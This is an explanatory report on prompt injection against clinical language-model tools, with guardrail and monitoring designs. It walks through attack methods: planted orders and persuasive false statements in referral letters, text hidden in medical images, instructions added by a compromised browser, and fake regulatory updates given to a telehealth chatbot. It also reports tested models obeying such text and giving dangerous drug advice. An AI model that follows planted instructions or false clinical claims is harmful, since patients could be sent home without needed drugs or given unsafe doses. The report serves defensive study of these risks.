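# Runtime guardrails and monitoring for prompt injection in clinical language-model tools

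## How clinical language-model tools read text, and where an attacker can write

A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Hospitals, clinics and patients use such models to answer questions, write notes, summarise records and prepare orders. The model's input comes from the company that built the tool, the person using it, and everyone who has written in the patient's record or in a document the tool looks up. Prompt injection is text that someone without authority over the tool places in this input to change the tool's output or actions. One defence is a guardrail, software outside the model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions while the tool runs, and allows, changes, blocks or escalates them. How much a guardrail can do depends on how the tool assembles the model's input and who can write into each part of it.

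### The tools in use

Four kinds of tool cover most clinical use, though many products combine them. Patient chatbots answer questions about symptoms and medicines, often with no clinician in the conversation. Documentation assistants write all or part of the record. *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* (Pennic, 2026) describes a launch in Florida that gave inpatient nurses an "ambient" tool, which drafts charting from speech at the bedside. Decision-support tools gather information relevant to a clinical decision, or propose one. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with a decision-support tool for outpatient visits, which pulls insights from patient records.

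The fourth kind is the agent connected to the electronic health record. An agent is a language-model system that chooses and makes tool calls over several steps. A tool call is a request by the model for other software to act, such as searching a record or drafting an order. Duke University's health system runs an agent named Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months. A clinician opens one patient's chart and types a task. Scout searches notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging reports in several steps, then returns a written answer with a citation for each claim. The clinician can also include records from other institutions. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, and it keeps no memory from one task to the next.

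Other agents can do more. Epic, the vendor of Duke's record system, now lets its own agents and those built by health systems fetch information from other companies' applications and perform tasks in them, according to Landi (2026) in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. Its competitor Oracle Health has launched an agent for hospital nurses that combines voice search, summaries and bedside charting, according to Pennic (2026) in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*.

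### From separate documents to one sequence of tokens

Suppose a physician asks such an agent to summarise an admission. The developer has already written a system prompt, the standing instructions on what the tool is for and what it must not do. Application software combines this with the physician's request using a template, a fixed text with gaps to fill. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of one template format, describes the result as trusted developer text interleaved with untrusted values supplied only when the tool runs.

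The model's first output may be a tool call, such as a search for recent cardiology notes. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context, which is the model's full input at that step. Fetching material from a record or document library and adding it to the context is called retrieval. The model then produces another tool call or an answer. After a few rounds, the physician's one-line request is a tiny part of the context. At Duke, the median task used 0.63 million tokens for the heaviest fifth of users and 0.39 million for the rest, though these totals probably count the same passages again at every step.

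Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters that each have their own number. Software converts the entire context into a single sequence of tokens and inserts markers that show where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins, and which stretches are tool results or the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers intend these types of text, called roles, to carry different privileges. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the system prompt should take priority over the user's message, and that the model should treat tool results as information rather than instructions.

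But the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence. The model has learned in training to treat text differently depending on its marker, and no separate mechanism enforces the difference. Ye and colleagues tested how well models learn this. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded the passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the marker's effect on that activity. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's actual reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. With every marker removed, it scored 83%. With the entire conversation marked as the user's words, it again scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. In this test, the wording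 affected the probe's scores more than the markers did. One conversation is thin evidence, but they found a similar pattern in several models when they put text in the style of a user's request inside a tool result.

A model that ignores a planted command may have identified it as text from a retrieved document, or may have matched it to a familiar attack from its training. Only the first kind of resistance would carry over to unfamiliar wording, and Ye and colleagues argue that present defences rely mostly on the second.

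Developers can still make an injection less likely to succeed by fencing off documents with delimiters, labelling them, or warning the model in plain language not to obey them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". It lists stronger separation as a research problem. Candidates include data blocks that the model cannot execute and outside policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action.

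### The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out the consequences in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for security professionals, many of whom thought prompt injection was a new form of an old problem. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote the article. The NCSC is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and does not disclose most staff surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

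SQL is the language applications use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types fragments of SQL into an ordinary field on a web page, a poorly written application pastes them into its query, and the database runs them as commands. Prompt injection looks similar because it also causes data to be treated as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application.

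Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but can't be fixed in the same way. Parameterised queries let an application send a database its command and the user's values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command, whatever the value contains. This works because a database processes commands and values differently. David C writes that in a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", so a developer has no separate channel for the referral letter. In his account, detecting injections, training models to give instructions priority and marking text as data all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks.

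David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into using its privileges on that party's behalf. A hospital agent fits this description well because it works with the physician's access to the record, which the author of an incoming letter lacks. If a sentence in the letter leads the agent to run a search or draft an order, the letter's author has used the physician's authority. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so he expects some risk to remain whatever product a hospital buys.

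Separating instructions from data is even harder in clinical text, because legitimate letters contain many instructions. A cardiologist might write "please repeat the potassium in two weeks", and a good discharge summary should include that request. If the model had to disregard every imperative in a retrieved document, it would miss some of the most useful sentences.

### Kinds of injection

Direct injection arrives in the user's message, while indirect injection arrives in material the tool reads, such as a letter, an image or a retrieved document. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example of each. In the first, a user tries to override a tool's instructions and obtain a list of patients with HIV. In the second, a documentation system processes imported notes that contain embedded instructions. An indirect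 attacker needs no login. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place content where the agent will look, such as in a web page, an email, a document or a database record.

Injections can also be divided into instructing injections, which give the model an order, and persuading injections, which give no order and read like ordinary clinical statements. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) use the example of a newborn exposed to HIV, who needs preventive antiviral treatment. A planted note claims that an expert consensus favours reassurance instead, without addressing the software. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) similarly observe in *MPIB*, a benchmark of medical prompt injection, that clinically phrased injections in retrieved documents resemble legitimate recommendations.

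Persuading injections also show a limit of the NCSC's argument, which concerns data that the model mistakes for an instruction. A model can correctly treat a persuading note as data and still believe it. Even a perfect equivalent of the parameterised query might therefore not stop such a note, just as a well-protected database can still store a wrong blood group. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of healthcare agents, links prompt injection to older security problems, since ordinary tampering with data can become prompt injection when that data goes into prompts.

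Jailbreaking overlaps with both, and sources define the boundary differently. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get past the model's own safeguards, for instance by framing a request for unsafe medical advice as fiction. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as a kind of direct attack and lists indirect injection separately, while Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only when the text impersonates a more privileged role. For a hospital, the practical difference is who wants the bad output. In a jailbreak, the user wants it and asks for something the model should refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the output may be something a model would not refuse on principle, such as advice to stop a blood thinner, which is right for some patients and dangerous for others.

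### Entry points, and who can write to them

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains, and a software provider has the right to decide what its tool returns, but neither has the right to redefine the user's task. Similarly, a referring physician may report findings and recommend treatment but has no authority to direct another hospital's software. The table applies this test to the places where text enters a clinical tool.

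| Entry point | Who can write to it | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient message | The patient, a carer with access, anyone who has taken over the account | Directly in a chatbot; indirectly when a clinician's tool reads the message later |
| Intake form | The patient or whoever fills in the form | Indirectly, as free text in the record |
| Copied note | Any clinician with writing access, here or at an earlier institution | Indirectly, often under a later author's name |
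| Referral letter | The referring clinician, office staff, anyone who handles the file on its way | Indirectly, as an imported document |
| Image | The patient who uploads a photograph, the clinic that made the scan, anyone who can edit the file | Directly if the user attaches it to a message; indirectly if the tool fetches it |
| Retrieved guideline | The publisher, the staff who maintain the hospital's library, any website author if the tool searches the web | Indirectly, with the standing of a reference work |
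| Tool result | The company behind the connected software, and everyone who can write to its data | Indirectly, in the middle of a task |
| Compromised browser | The author of malicious code on the user's device | Directly, as a change to the user's own message |

Patient messages and intake forms are the easiest places for an attacker to write, because doing so takes no professional credentials. Clinicians also routinely copy old text into new notes, so a planted sentence can outlast the document it came in and reappear under a trusted clinician's name. Images need the same care as text. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions embedded in text and in images made models less accurate at detecting malignant lesions.

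A compromised browser can carry out a direct injection without the user's knowledge. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated code that adds hidden instructions to a patient's first message after the patient writes it and before it reaches the model. A hospital that trusts whatever a logged-in user sends has no protection against this attack.

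The MPIB benchmark puts a poisoned document into the context of every indirect case, and Sakib and colleagues do not address how injected text enters a record. Their results concern what happens once the text is there, so they don't show how often attackers use these entry points or how hard it is to plant the text.

### An invented case: the discharge-summary assistant

In a hypothetical hospital, physicians use an assistant to draft discharge summaries. Like Scout, it searches one patient's record in several steps, includes documents from outside institutions, and cites its sources. It can also prepare medication-list changes and a follow-up referral, which take effect only when a physician approves them, as Goh and colleagues suggest for discharge assistants.

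The patient is a 78-year-old woman recovering from pneumonia. She has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form, and she has had a stroke. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent another. Her blood count and kidney function are normal, and the record shows no bleeding.

Her file includes a PDF referral letter from an outside clinic. Most of the letter is genuine, but the referring physician did not write one paragraph near the end. In that paragraph, the attacker writes in the tone of a specialist that, according to a cardiology team, she no longer benefits from a blood thinner and should go home without one. The paragraph includes no test result or event that would explain the change. This is a persuading injection. In a second version of the letter, the attacker instead plants a sentence telling the software to leave apixaban off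 the discharge list, which is an instructing injection with the same aim.

The physician asks for a discharge summary. The assistant searches for outside correspondence, and the letter enters the context along with the system prompt, the request, the laboratory results and the ward notes. If the injection succeeds, the assistant omits apixaban from the draft and prepares a medication change for approval. The summary reads well and may even cite the letter accurately, because the letter does contain the statement.

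A rule that guards against ordinary errors could fail here. Yeh and colleagues report that when clinicians at Duke found that a discharge-summary task occasionally added up doses wrongly, the developers told Scout to copy medication information word for word and calculate nothing. An assistant following that rule would also copy the planted recommendation. The citation is more helpful, because a physician who opens it would see that the recommendation came from an outside letter, not from the hospital's own cardiologists. A physician who signs the summary without opening the citation would send a woman at high risk of stroke home without the drug that protects her.

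## What injected text has done to clinical models

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether planted text can change what a model tells patients and clinicians, and it often does. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations where researchers planted the text themselves. Outside simulations, security researchers have manipulated one company's public health chatbot, and businesses have tried to plant promotional instructions in general-purpose assistants.

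### Simulated consultations

The compromised-browser attack was the second part of an experiment by Lee and colleagues. In the first and larger part, they ran 216 scripted conversations between a patient and a model, 108 with an injection and 108 without. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, lightweight models of a kind common in health services with few resources. Each model went through 12 clinical scenarios three times under each condition. In each scenario, the attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular substance. One was red ginseng for high blood pressure, which would mainly do harm by delaying proper treatment. Another was thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, which could cause severe birth defects.

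All the conversations had the same six turns. The patient described a complaint, went through an assessment and asked for treatment at the third turn, when software added the injection to the patient's message. The model made its main recommendation at the fourth turn, the patient asked about safety at the fifth, and the model gave follow-up advice at the sixth. Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the fourth turn contained a recommendation that was unsafe or contraindicated, meaning ruled out by the patient's condition.

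The injections were of two kinds. Those promoting ginseng, or the opioid oxycodone for patients with a cough, used details of the patient's own case to make the recommendation seem reasonable. For the most dangerous requests, the injected text contained invented meta-analyses or guideline extracts attributed to reputable sources.

The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), while 4 of the 108 controls produced unsafe recommendations. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the attacker's recommendation every time. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts and resisted three of the opioid attacks.

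The bad advice often persisted after the patient asked about safety. It was still present at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%), including 31 of 36 for Gemini, 30 of 36 for GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 36 for Claude. Half of the attacked opioid dialogues still contained the bad advice at the end, but so did 10 of the 36 opioid controls, in a mild form. Some of the attack's apparent lasting effect in the opioid dialogues is therefore probably the models' ordinary tendency to suggest opioids for pain.

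Lee and colleagues' figures by severity don't match their list of scenarios. They report that injections succeeded in 33 of 36 extremely-high-harm dialogues and 42 of 45 high-harm dialogues, but the scenario list implies 45 extremely-high-harm dialogues and 36 high-harm ones. They may have swapped the two labels, because switching them back would put Claude's refusals in the right groups. Either way, injections succeeded more than 90% of the time at both levels, so the models did not resist them noticeably more often when the potential harm was greater.

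In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, this time with the injection in the patient's first message. It succeeded in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the one unsuccessful run, Claude began to use the injected material and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the controls. The results show that larger models were vulnerable, but five runs per model are too few to give a reliable success rate. Even five successes out of five give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 100%. The test also does not show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more vulnerable than the older Haiku, because Lee and colleagues had refined the attack since testing Haiku.

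### Text inside medical images

Models that read images can also follow instructions placed in them. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected images from 18 patients with confirmed and clearly visible cancers, three each of liver CT scans, liver MRI scans, liver ultrasound scans, melanoma photographs, endoscopy images and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image and injected an instruction to overlook the cancer. In 594 attacks, they put this instruction in the written prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it.

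| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

In this study the attack success rate is essentially the increase in the share of cancers missed, so it excludes cancers the model would have missed anyway. It is therefore not comparable with the 94.4% in the consultation experiment, where Lee and colleagues did not subtract the rate of unsafe advice in the controls, which was very low.

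Instructions in the preceding image did less damage than the other two kinds. Faint or very small text, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well on the Claude models. A hospital therefore can't depend on a radiologist's glance at an incoming image to catch injected text.

Clusmann and colleagues also tested three simple defences: a prompt telling the model to behave ethically, a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content and reviewed the first answer, and both together. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical prompt reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

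Even without an attacker, these models read scans poorly, missing between 17% and 41% of cancers that should have been easy to see. A specialised product might behave differently. But the tendency to rely on written text more than on the tissue itself also appeared in a second experiment, which involved no attacker. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues studied the notes that pathologists write on glass slides, such as a tumour's stage or the number of affected lymph nodes. At five German institutions, an average of 18.1% of slides had pen marks, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

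The group gave Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o slides with a correct label, a wrong label or none. Without a label, the models' average accuracy was between 31% and 64%, depending on the task. With a wrong label, it was zero for all three models. Telling them to look only at the tissue made no significant difference.

A pathologist's note isn't prompt injection, because nobody wrote it to manipulate the tool, but such notes make injected text harder to filter out. Software that erased all writing from incoming slides would remove an attacker's text along with lymph-node counts that the hospital wants to keep.

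### False statements without an order

Another group of studies comes closer to the case of the invented referral letter, whose paragraph about apixaban gives the software no order. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues, working with the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, gave six chatbots 300 clinical scenarios, each containing one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin". HealthDay reports that the chatbots elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. These figures measure how often a model builds on something false. They are not attack success rates, because the researchers weren't trying to produce any particular recommendation.

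Omar and colleagues then added a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. The average error rate fell from 66% to 44%, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. That is a drop of a third, less than the "nearly in half" that one of the senior researchers claims in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The warning takes almost no effort to add, so a developer may as well include it, but a tool that still accepts 44% of false details needs other protection.

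The group's next study, from February 2026, resembles the apixaban case even more closely. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how the researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. They also used health myths from Reddit and scenarios written by physicians, and ran more than a million prompts in total across nine models. One altered summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

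Altered text in retrieved guidelines can also mislead models. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues showed 21 models a patient case with genuine and altered versions of a guideline extract and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The models' success depended on the kind of alteration. They chose the genuine extract 93% of the time when the other was marked as an old version, 62% when it contained an injected command, 60% when it reversed a recommendation, and 57% when it contained a false endorsement. For some of the better models, the gap between injected commands and the last two alterations was much larger. GPT-4.1 rejected 90% of the extracts with injected commands but only 60% of those with a reversed recommendation and 55% of those with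 a false endorsement. A hospital that tests its tool only with injected commands could get a reassuring score from a model that often accepts false medical content.

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, accuracy also depended on the order of the two extracts. It was 82.3% when the altered extract came second and 36.7% when it came first, because the models tended to choose whichever they saw first. Retrieval software also orders documents, so an attacker who got a false guideline to the top of the list might benefit from the same tendency.

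Models can also become less accurate over the course of a conversation. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* tested five models on medical examination questions while misleading material accumulated over several turns. In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.5%. Misleading context often reduced accuracy more than explicitly suggesting the wrong answer.

### What the simulations assume

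In all of these experiments, the attacker's text has already reached the model. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave the attacker still more control by writing malicious instructions to accompany real patient notes. These instructions cut the share of patients for whom GPT-4 recommended vaccination from 100% to 4%, and raised its recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 0.5% to 81%. Someone who can write a tool's instructions has roughly the developer's control over it, so the experiment is poor evidence of what an attacker could do with a letter in a patient's record.

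A 94% success rate also leaves out whether a hospital's tool would retrieve the text and whether a clinician would act on the result.

The experiments also mostly lack the protections that a finished product might have. Lee and colleagues connected directly to the models, with no production guardrail and no clinician checking the advice, so the only protection was the developers' safety training. The results are a useful baseline for measuring a guardrail, but they are not a forecast of how a protected tool would perform in a hospital.

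The number of distinct cases is also small. The 108 attacked dialogues in the consultation experiment came from 12 scripts, and all the attacks in the oncology experiment used the same 18 patients. Repeating a script three times shows whether a model's answer is stable, but it adds no new patients.

Lee, Clusmann, Yang, Gorenshtein and their colleagues tested no model released in 2026, and developers have since replaced even the flagship models of October 2025. Researchers have continued to study medical injection, including in the MPIB benchmark by Lee, Jang and Choi and a study by Sakib and colleagues of systems in which several models cooperate. But published tests do not yet show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do in these consultations or with these images.

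Newer models have not always been safer. Yang and colleagues found GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 more susceptible than the older Llama 2 models. In the guideline experiment, however, the share of correct choices against injected commands ranged from 12% for Mixtral, released in 2023, to 98% for DeepSeek Reasoner, released in 2025. Models seem to have become better at resisting injected commands, but DeepSeek Reasoner chose correctly only 68% of the time when the alteration reversed a recommendation.

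The simulations may also understate the danger because most used fixed scripts. A determined attacker can use an adaptive attack, revising the text in response to the defence or to the tool's earlier answers.

### Cases in deployed tools

The clearest case in a deployed health tool is a demonstration from January 2026, when Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI, manipulated the public chatbot of Doctronic, a New York telehealth company. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the researchers gave the chatbot fake regulatory updates. It then gave the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual level for most adults, and stated that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. The attack was a direct injection, and much of it worked by persuasion.

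The story attracted attention because Doctronic also runs a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. Mindgard did not test that system. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, describes it as structurally different in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026). The Utah system can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, from a list of 190 medicines that excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin, and it checks doses against outside databases. Pavelle argues that a researcher may get the chatbot to say it will change a prescription, but that saying so cannot change it.

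If that description is accurate, the attack could not have produced a tripled OxyContin prescription in Utah. The description comes from the company, though. The state's AI office agrees with it, but Mindgard's founder said the firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Limits on prescribing also don't protect the chatbot's other outputs. Axios notes that a malicious user could influence the medical summaries it writes during a session, and a physician might later rely on one. Mindgard says it reported the problem twice in January and that Doctronic's support system closed the ticket both times while the flaws remained.

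Companies have made real attempts to inject prompts into general-purpose assistants for their own gain. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different injected prompts from 31 companies, including health businesses. The companies had hidden the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled message that asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. One health service wanted assistants to treat it as a source of expertise in future conversations.

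These were legitimate businesses looking for publicity, and the effect varied between assistants and over time. None of the attempts targeted a hospital's clinical tool, but a patient who clicked such a button might later get health advice biased towards one company's website without knowing why. An assistant without memory between tasks, such as Duke's Scout, would not carry the instruction into the next one.

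There appear to be no public, confirmed cases of prompt injection harming a patient. Neither Axios nor MedCity News reports an injury from the Doctronic chatbot, and Microsoft's examples of harm are hypothetical. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful injection could easily pass for an ordinary mistake. If the woman in the invented case went home without apixaban and had a stroke, her doctors would see a drug missing from a discharge list. They would have little reason to suspect the referral letter unless the hospital had kept a record of what the assistant read.

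## How a guardrail layer enforces security policy on each request

Most of the models in those experiments ran without a guardrail. In a finished product, other software can inspect text or actions each time they pass between parts of the tool. Goh and colleagues propose a workflow with four layers of checks. Access control confirms the user's identity and limits how often they can send requests. Input validation screens text for known injection patterns before it reaches the model. Output governance checks that any tool call falls within the tool's permitted scope. In human review, a clinician or administrator approves or rejects high-impact actions, such as changing a record or starting a referral. Approved actions and ordinary answers pass through a final content filter.

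Goh and colleagues note that the proposed workflow still needs validation in real hospitals. It also validates input before the model runs, but an agent reads much of its text afterwards, as its searches return results. The invented discharge-summary assistant shows where the checks would have to go.

### Following one request

When the physician types a request for a discharge summary, the guardrail has the message and the physician's identity. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical check, built for a customer-support chatbot. Software converts the message to a standard form, compares it with a library of known attack phrases, and runs a small classifier that gives it an injection score between 0 and 1. A high score blocks the message, while a middling score lets it through with a flag that later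 checks can use. The physician's harmless request passes. This check cannot examine the referral letter, which has not arrived yet.

The assistant then searches for outside correspondence and retrieves the letter. In Ahmed and colleagues' design, the guardrail checks each retrieved passage against a shorter list of patterns, and either drops a matching passage or admits it with a warning label. The guardrail receives the passage's text and, if the software passes it along, the name of the source. This scan might catch the version of the letter that tells the software to leave apixaban off the list, but the version that relies on persuasion contains no instruction for the patterns to match. A scanner that checks one passage at a time also has no access to the rest of the chart, which shows a previous stroke and no bleeding.

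Next, the application combines the system prompt, the request and the retrieved text. A guardrail at this point has the model's entire input, including text that the earlier checks did not cover, such as tool descriptions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious tool descriptions as a separate route of attack.

Ahmed and colleagues label each part of the prompt by its origin and add an instruction that ranks the developer's text first, retrieved documents second and the user's message last. Retrieved text may supply facts, but it may not change the tool's role or override the developer. This ranking suits a public chatbot whose users may be attackers, but a hospital would not want an outside letter to outrank its own physician. The ranking also wouldn't stop the persuading paragraph, which only supplies a "fact". Like role markers,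 the labels work only as far as the model follows them, and inspecting the prompt does not reveal whether it will.

Suppose the model responds with a tool call to prepare a medication change. Unlike a letter, the call has a regular structure, with a tool name and labelled values for the patient, the drug and the change. A guardrail can check these values exactly, but they don't reliably show why the change was requested. A request to stop apixaban looks the same whether it came from a forged paragraph or a cardiologist's real decision.

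After each permitted call, the software returns a result to the model. Search results are new text and need the same scan as the letter. Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot retrieves documents only once, before the model runs, whereas the discharge assistant would need a scan after every search. A guardrail can check that the result concerns the right patient, but it usually can't establish who wrote the text in the connected system.

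The last opportunity to enforce policy is when the draft is finished. Ahmed and colleagues compare the draft with the system prompt to catch leaks, score it for harmful content, and measure how far its meaning differs from a sample of normal answers. A discharge summary that omits apixaban would probably pass all three checks, because it leaks nothing, contains no offensive or dangerous text, and resembles other discharge summaries. Software would need to compare the draft with the patient's diagnoses and medication list to detect the missing drug.

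Ahmed and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3% with all their layers running, averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot delivered a response that met the attacker's goal, such as leaking the system prompt or abandoning the chatbot's role. The result supports checking at several points, but it provides little evidence that the layers would stop a false clinical statement in a letter.

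### Rules about one message and rules about a history

The simplest guardrails use fixed rules that look for a particular word, pattern or type of data. They are quick and predictable, but in a hospital they can block too many legitimate requests, because those requests also involve health data. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) tested a rule that blocked any tool call containing payment details, a date of birth, a government ID number or health data. On a simulated healthcare agent, the rule blocked none of the plainest harmless requests, but it blocked 56% of a second set of harmless requests, such as asking to look up a chart again.

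Programmable guardrails let developers write their own rules, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit has a dedicated language for this. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) describes the toolkit as providing checks on inputs, outputs and the execution of actions. A hospital's developer could, for example, write a rule that gives a fixed reply whenever a patient asks a chatbot to change a dose. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the toolkit's default rule for prompt injection classifies the intent of the user's message and filters the answer. A developer who relied on that default alone would have no check on the referral letter.

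AgentSpec, a research system, applies the same idea to an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, and the software evaluates it just before the agent acts. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), ClawGuard, another research system, has the user confirm a set of rules for the session and then blocks tool calls whose values break them.

Meta's LlamaFirewall instead combines several detectors. One detects jailbreaks, another checks whether the agent's behaviour still fits its stated goal, and a third scans any code the agent writes for security flaws. In the discharge case, the goal check would be the most relevant, because searching for another patient's record would clearly not fit a request for this patient's summary. But preparing a medication change might fit the request, since reviewing medicines is a normal part of discharge.

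Some policies depend on earlier events. For example, an assistant may write a medication change only if a clinician has approved it, which the tool call alone does not show. Kahani and colleagues built a monitor called C-Trace for such rules. It records an agent's run as a sequence of user messages, answers, tool calls, tool results, consents and requests to erase data. Software labels each of these events with the types of data it contains and the purposes it serves, and the monitor re-evaluates its rules each time an event arrives.

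Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four rules from European data-protection law. The rules require consent, limit data to declared purposes and to what each purpose needs, and forbid disclosing a person's data after that person has asked for its erasure. In the healthcare case, based on a Stanford benchmark for medical agents, a simulated user tried to make an agent running on GPT-4o-mini break each rule in 100 dialogues. The researchers had set the agent up never to refuse. Without a monitor, the agent collected unnecessary data in 85% of the relevant dialogues and disclosed erased data in 40%.

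Microsoft's Presidio, which recognises personal data in individual messages, reduced unnecessary collection to 46%. It left disclosure after erasure at 40% because it could not connect a disclosure to the earlier erasure request. C-Trace reduced all four kinds of violation to zero, provided that every event was labelled correctly.

The zero mainly confirms that the rules work as written, because with perfect labels the monitor will catch any violation that appears in the sequence. Kahani and colleagues then removed 10% of the labels at random. In the healthcare case, the monitor missed 12% of erasure-rule violations and 10% of consent-rule violations. With half the labels removed, it missed 48% and 42%. A hospital using this kind of monitor would need to test the labelling on its own records, where abbreviations and copied notes could make labelling harder. The attacks came from the user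 and concerned privacy, so the experiment did not test a poisoned letter or a clinical recommendation.

### Turning one policy into code

A hospital's written policy might require a clinician's approval before the assistant writes a medication change to the record. In Goh and colleagues' division of work, a clinical governance committee defines what the tool may do and what oversight it needs. Developers and vendors build the technical controls, hospital IT staff configure and monitor them, and clinicians approve individual actions.

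Before a developer can program the policy, the committee has to settle several details. It must decide which tool calls count as writing a medication change, which staff may approve one, and whether approval covers a single change or the whole list. It also has to say where a valid approval comes from. One possible version looks like this:

```
when the assistant requests a tool call:

    if call.tool is not in MEDICATION_WRITE_TOOLS:
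        go to the next rule

    search the event log for an approval where
        approval.source   = the record system's approval screen
        approval.role     is in APPROVING_ROLES
        approval.patient  = call.patient
        approval.change   = call.change
        approval.time     < call.time
        approval.used     = no

    if the log does not respond:   BLOCK
    if there is no such approval:  hold the call and ASK the physician
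    otherwise:                     mark the approval as used, then ALLOW
```

In the invented case, the assistant requests to stop apixaban. The guardrail finds no approval, holds the call and shows the physician the proposed change. If the physician approves it, the record system adds an approval to the log, and the guardrail evaluates the call again. If the assistant then requests a different dose of another drug, the earlier approval doesn't match, so the guardrail holds the new call and shows it to the physician.

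The line about the source of the approval is particularly important for prompt injection, because an attacker could add a sentence to the letter claiming that a consultant had already approved the change. C-Trace handles a similar claim in Kahani and colleagues' example of an online shop, where a user says they agreed to marketing emails the day before. The monitor accepts consent only from the application's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form, so it treats the user's statement as ordinary text and the email is not sent. The medication rule likewise does not accept the letter's claim as approval.

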